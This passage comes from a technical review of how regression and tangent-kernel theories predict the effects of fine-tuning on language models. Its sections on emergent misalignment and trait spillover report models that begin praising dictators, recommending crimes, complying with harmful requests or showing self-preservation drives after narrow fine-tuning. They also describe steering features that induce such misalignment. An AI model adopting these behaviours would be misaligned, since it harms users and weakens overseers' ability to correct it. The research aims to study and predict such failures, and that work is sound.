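In an example from the paper, the student has a feature equal to the label y, while the teacher's feature is √0.6·y + √0.4·ζ, where ζ is noise of the same size as y. The teacher's best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49ζ, which leaves an error of 0.4y − 0.49ζ and an average squared error of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4. The student's main component can express y but not ζ, so it copies only the 0.6y and has an average squared error of 0.16. On the training data, the student may still reproduce the teacher's labels almost perfectly, including the noise, using thousands of tiny random features. Those features contribute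 almost nothing on new inputs.

The student's error is the square of the teacher's in this example. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies the same relationship in networks with random features.

### A forecast without labels

The formula for the gap needs the true labels, which nobody would have when supervising a system on questions that people can't answer. Xue and colleagues therefore use the largest value that ‖P_s(I − P_w)u‖ can take for any vector of labels u with length 1. A value near 0 means the teacher can express everything the student can, so the student has few mistakes to copy. In the example, the value is √0.4, or about 0.63.

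They tested this measure in three settings, each with one student and many possible teachers:

| Task | Student | Teachers | What the student trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Linear head |
| Moral judgements | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | Linear head |
| Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | All weights |

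The last two rows together cover 52 language models. In all three settings, teachers with a lower value of the measure tended to produce better students. The measure also reflected differences between teachers that model size did not. Some of the smallest molecular transformers were better teachers than larger ones, probably because they had trained for longer.

The third row is the most important test of the proxy, because the theory assumes that features stay fixed, and this experiment let them change. Xue and colleagues used the activations from every layer of the original models as the features, since the last layer alone gave worse results. They also tried up to 98 combinations of settings for each dataset and reported the best. Even the worst combination gave a rank correlation of about 0.6, so the correlation does not appear only with the best settings.

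This is probably the most successful prediction that a regression theory has made about fine-tuned language models. The measure ranks 28 teachers by how good a student each is likely to produce, but it doesn't predict how many questions a student will get right. The result also doesn't show that fine-tuning was lazy, because the features were activations, not gradients.

### Students that learn new features

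Burns and his co-workers found that weak-to-strong training worked with a linear head on fixed features, but worked better when training updated all the student's weights. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, try to explain the extra gain. In their theory, the student is a two-layer network that already represents, for each task, an s-dimensional subspace containing the relevant direction. Training on the teacher's outputs must then find the direction within that subspace. They prove that this takes a number of steps roughly proportional to s^(3/2), however many dimensions the input has. Under some further conditions, the student also keeps its features for other tasks, whereas standard fine-tuning can damage them if their directions resemble the new one. They tested the theory only on synthetic data.

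*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what pretraining contributes. The target in its theory is a non-linear function of one weighted sum of the inputs, like the earlier example (w·x)² but harder to learn. A random starting direction in d dimensions has a cosine of only about 1/√d with the right one. The paper shows that a student starting there makes no progress with the amount of data allowed, even if it has the true labels. The student can improve on its teacher if pretraining has already brought it close enough to the right direction. The proof guarantees this only within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of that direction, depending on the activation function, but in simulations starting points up to about 50 degrees away also worked.

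They then used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with labels from a 1-billion-weight model of the same family. Students from the earliest checkpoints failed, later ones did steadily better, and then performance levelled off. Linear probe accuracy on a checkpoint predicted how well it did as a student, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on a dataset about harmless answers. Probe accuracy was a better predictor than pretraining loss.

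These students were linear heads on frozen activations, just as probes are, so the two numbers should be close unless the teacher's labels are very poor. The result is therefore not strong evidence of a direct link between claim A and weak-to-strong generalization. The change over pretraining is more informative, because a fixed-feature theory can describe each checkpoint separately but cannot predict when the features will become good enough.

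### Emergent misalignment

In the cases so far, the student was tested on the task it had been taught, but fine-tuning can also change answers to questions unrelated to the training data. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and his co-workers discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. In the original work, it was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

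Researchers soon found directions for this change. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes one by averaging the difference in activations between an aligned and a misaligned answer to each of 50 prompts. According to the paper, such a direction may also pick up differences in content or style. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets learned the same linear representation of general misalignment.

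A model can also learn only the narrow behavior, such as giving bad medical advice without misbehaving elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues trained such a model by adding a KL penalty to the loss, and found a separate direction for the narrow solution. The general solution had a lower training loss and was more robust to perturbation, which may be why ordinary fine-tuning produces it.

Other researchers used sparse autoencoders. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it pushes the original model towards misaligned answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues steered single features in four open models. This made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned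 models almost to normal.

Nadaf tested whether Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct needs such directions to become misaligned. He ran the model on the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful, and used the differences in its activations to find a small subspace. Removing that subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked learning from the fine-tuning data altogether. Applying the same projection to the weight gradients had no effect, so finding a good direction in activation space was not enough to identify which weight updates to block.

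Some findings suggest that the directions are less stable than this. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that misalignment can return through other features after researchers block a chosen set. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that how quickly a misaligned model recovers depends on something as superficial as the length of the training answers, and it finds only limited evidence for a stable internal signature.

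All of this evidence concerns the effects of fine-tuning on a model, and most of it came after those effects had been observed. Soligo and colleagues mention a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment; a useful proxy would have predicted it better than the experts did.

### Why a local edit can spread

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that in the lazy regime some side effects are unavoidable. Their theorem uses the gradients that define the tangent kernel. For a model with one output, the argument in the linear case has three steps:

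1. Gradient descent changes the weights by a sum of multiples of the gradients on the fine-tuning examples. The total change Δ therefore lies in the space spanned by those gradients, which they call the fine-tuning tangent space.
2. The change has to correct the errors on the fine-tuning examples. If r is the list of errors and σ is the most that a weight change of length 1 can alter the list of outputs on these examples, then Δ must have a length of at least ‖r‖/σ.
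3. Now take some other population of inputs. Let γ² be the smallest average squared change in their outputs that any weight change of length 1 within the tangent space can cause. The average squared change is then at least γ²‖Δ‖², and so at least

γ²‖r‖²/σ².

In the earlier network with two weights, the gradient was (2, 0) at x₁ and (0.5, 3) at x. Correcting an error of 2 at x₁ means adding 1 to the first weight. σ is 2, and γ is 0.5 because a step of length 1 along the first weight changes the output at x by 0.5. The bound on the squared change at x is 0.25 × 4/4 = 0.25, which equals the square of the actual change, 0.5. If the gradient at x had been (0, 3), γ would be zero and the correction would not change the output at x.

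Penalizing the size of the weight change doesn't help prevent spillover if the edit still has to succeed, because the errors determine how far the weights must move. The penalty can only make the edit less complete. Avoiding spillover requires changing the directions in which the weights move.

Real networks are not linear in their weights, so Awasthi and colleagues have to control two further errors. The gradients change during training, which takes the weights slightly outside the original tangent space, and the first-order expansion is not exact. Both shrink faster than the main effect as the initial errors on the fine-tuning examples get smaller, so the same bound holds up to a constant factor if those initial errors are small enough.

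The theorem's guarantee becomes weaker with more fine-tuning examples. γ is a minimum over every direction in the tangent space, so one direction with no effect on the other inputs is enough to make it zero, and more examples add more directions. The theorem also bounds only the size of a change, not its sign. It could explain why a model's answers about dictators change after training on insecure code, but not why they become worse.

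Awasthi and colleagues experimented with linear regression and small non-linear networks, including one with a single attention layer. They trained each model on inputs from two populations, A and B, then changed the labels of a few inputs from A and fine-tuned on them. When the two populations lay near subspaces of six dimensions, the change on B grew with the number of dimensions the subspaces shared. In another experiment, B was centred on the same point as A but more spread out, and the change on B grew as its points moved further out. This follows for a linear model, since the change in output at x is Δ·x, where Δ is the change in weights, so a larger x gives a larger change. The result contradicts the intuition that fine-tuning mostly affects inputs close to the training examples.

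Awasthi and colleagues did not test any language models, and they say that fine-tuning real ones needs more detailed study. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes how a fine-tuning update can start at right angles to the directions that matter for safety and then bend towards them, because the gradient rotates as the weights move. A calculation based on the starting gradients would therefore not reveal the danger.

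### Forecasts from the first step and from activations

Nadaf made a first-order forecast of this kind for a real language model. For each prompt in a set unrelated to the training data, he computed the difference in log-probability between a misaligned and an aligned answer, which he calls the margin. He then predicted how the margin would move by taking the inner product of its gradient with Adam's first training step, as in the kernel for Adam described earlier.

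The forecast ranked prompts well. Over up to 375 training steps, it correlated with the actual movement of the margins at 0.77 to 0.80. This relation was almost the same after 20 steps as after 375, so most of the predictable change happened very early.

The forecast was much worse at identifying harmful training data. Insecure code pushed the margins towards misalignment slightly more than the same code with an educational framing, but harmless chat pushed them more than either. After 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. The forecast mainly captured that training shifts the answers to some prompts more easily than the answers to others, whatever the data.

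Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found something similar with a simpler method. They took the activations for each test question before fine-tuning, squared their projections on 150 directions, and used linear regression to predict how harmless the answers were after fine-tuning. In models with 32 billion weights, the regression explained 20–50% of the variation in harmlessness on questions left out of the fit. Linear regression on fixed features of the original model can therefore partly predict which questions will go wrong, but it must first be fitted to the results for some of the questions.

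Persona vectors are meant to help researchers predict, from the training data alone, whether fine-tuning will strengthen an unwanted trait in a model. Chen and co-workers introduced the method in 2025, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes it. To find a vector for a trait such as "evil" or "sycophantic", researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to show its opposite. A second model checks that the answers fit, and the vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. Before fine-tuning, researchers can project the activations for a training dataset onto this vector. If the training answers lie further along the "evil" vector than the model's own answers would, fine-tuning should make the model more evil.

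Chen and co-workers reported that this difference predicted how strongly a chat model showed the trait after fine-tuning, and that it could flag individual training examples. Of the forecasts discussed so far, this one relies most directly on claim A, because it needs only a concept direction. It can predict only traits that someone has thought to look for and has found a vector for.

The method also depends on the vector staying meaningful during fine-tuning, and there is good evidence that it does. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable persona vectors in OLMo-3-7B after only 0.22% of pretraining, and these still steered the finished chat model. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so a vector can steer the model long before it reaches its final direction.

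In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from number sequences generated by a teacher model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on these sequences installs a direction in the student that aligns closely with the teacher's steering vector. The alignment rose steadily during training, but stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. So fine-tuning can have nearly the same effect as adding one vector, even when a person reading the data would see only numbers.

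### Scaling laws and double descent

Researchers also often use regression theories to explain broader patterns in learning, such as the scaling law, in which a model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data.

Kernel regression can produce such a law. In one example, the target's component along the kernel eigenvector with the i-th largest eigenvalue has squared size i^(−1.3). If the labels contain no noise and the eigenvalues fall steadily, n examples are enough to learn roughly the first n components. The remaining error is the sum of the squared sizes of the other components, which is proportional to n^(−0.3), so ten times as much data halves the error.

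The image classifier that Vyas and colleagues trained improved at almost exactly this rate, but its tangent kernels improved more slowly. Regression predicts the shape of the curve correctly, but the exponent depends on a kernel that changes during training. Fitting the exponent afterwards only describes the curve, so to forecast how a language model scales, a theorist would have to measure the eigenvalues and the components of the target, then state the exponent before anyone trains the larger models. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) extends scaling laws to students with weaker teachers, but again for regression on random features.

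Double descent is the other pattern. As a model gets larger, its error on new data can rise to a peak and then fall again. Linear regression shows why. Suppose there are n data points and p independent Gaussian features, the labels contain noise of variance 1, and the regression chooses the smallest weights that fit best. The expected error due to noise is p/(n − p − 1) when p is well below n, and n/(p − n − 1) when p is well above it. For 100 data points this gives:

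| Features | Error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

When there are about as many features as data points, only one set of weights fits the data exactly, and those weights usually have to be very large to reproduce the noise. With more features, many sets fit exactly, and the one with the smallest weights adds less error on new data. A ridge penalty can remove the peak in test error.

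The table leaves out the part of the target that the regression fails to learn. With 1,000 independent features and 100 data points, the regression misses 90% of the signal on average. The larger model is therefore better only if its features suit the target, which is an assumption in a theory with fixed features.

Double descent is probably more relevant to fine-tuning than to pretraining. Test error peaks when a model can only just fit its training data exactly. In pretraining, a language model trains on most of its text only once or a few times, and the next word is often unpredictable, so the model stays far from an exact fit. But a student model fine-tuned on a few thousand labels from a weak teacher can fit them exactly, as in the example with y and ζ.

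### In-context learning as regression

A language model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In 2023, Chi Han and co-authors proposed that it does so by a form of kernel regression. Given examples x₁, …, x_n with labels y₁, …, y_n and a new input x, the predicted label is

(K(x, x₁)y₁ + … + K(x, x_n)y_n) / (K(x, x₁) + … + K(x, x_n)).

This is an average of the labels weighted by similarity. Unlike the kernel regression defined earlier, it doesn't require solving for the weights. If a new film review has similarities of 4, 1 and 1 with three examples labelled 1 (positive), 0 (negative) and 1, the prediction is 5/6, or about 83% positive.

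This idea fits attention naturally, because each head uses softmax weights to average vectors from earlier positions. If those vectors encode labels, the head computes a weighted average of the labels. Han and co-authors proved that ideal Bayesian inference from a prompt approaches this formula as the number of examples grows, and reported that attention and activations in pretrained language models matched it. The account also explains why examples similar to the question help most.

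A related proposal is that the model carries out gradient descent within its activations. Starting from zero weights, one gradient descent step for linear regression on all the examples gives the weights ηΣy_ix_i, so the prediction for a new input x is ηΣy_i(x_i·x). An attention head without the softmax can compute this sum.

Both formulas give the same answer regardless of the order of the examples, which makes them easy to test. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B with gradient descent on the same examples. The order of the examples affected the two to different degrees, and their performance did not match consistently across datasets and numbers of examples. Letting the similarity depend on position could repair the kernel account, but researchers would then have to measure the kernel in the model instead of deriving it from the task.

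A weighted average of labels also can't represent how confidence grows as evidence accumulates. If every example in the prompt has the label 1, the average is 1 after the first example and can't rise any further. But in the study of personas by Bigelow and colleagues, the log-odds of the matching answer kept growing with the number of examples N, as N^(1−α). A weighted average may still fairly describe how a single head combines examples.

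### Which traits change together

The tangent kernel predicts that side effects between traits are symmetric, and someone can test this without computing the kernel. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of a model's scores on traits A and B. A small gradient step that raises A, with learning rate η, changes B by η(g_A·g_B), and a step that raises B with the same learning rate changes A by the same amount.

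In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models, including Qwen3.5-9B and the 120-billion-weight Nemotron-3-Super, towards one of 24 traits at a time. They then scored each model on all the other traits to measure side effects. Training for cooperation, for example, made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training a model to claim that it is sentient strengthened its drive for self-preservation.

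They then compared several ways of predicting the side effects of supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers:

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with the measured side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A prompt asking the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to about 0.35 |
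| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| Symmetry | 0.18 |

Symmetry did badly for supervised fine-tuning but reached 0.56 for reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning used the trait's score as its reward, so it came close to following g_A, while supervised fine-tuning imitates particular answers, and its gradient can point elsewhere. It may also matter that reinforcement learning often stays closer to the lazy regime, as found earlier. Neither result is a strict test of the tangent kernel, because these were complete training runs rather than small steps, and an optimizer like Adam can break the symmetry by itself.

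A prediction that ignores which trait the model was trained on, and assumes that fine-tuning always has its average effect, reaches 0.58 (third row of the table). In Qwen3.5-9B, that average effect was largely a drift back towards the model as it was before its chat training. Nadaf's first-step forecast had a similar weakness, since it mostly identified the prompts that any training would move. A kernel forecast should therefore have to beat this average-effect prediction, and preferably also the 0.71 from running the experiment on another model.

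So far, linear models have ranked options well within a pretrained model whose features researchers have already measured, such as which teacher will produce the better student or which questions fine-tuning will affect most. They have not predicted how large an effect will be, which new features training will create, or how a model will generalise from unfamiliar training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason narrow data generalises so broadly as still contested, more than a year after researchers found the first directions for this effect.
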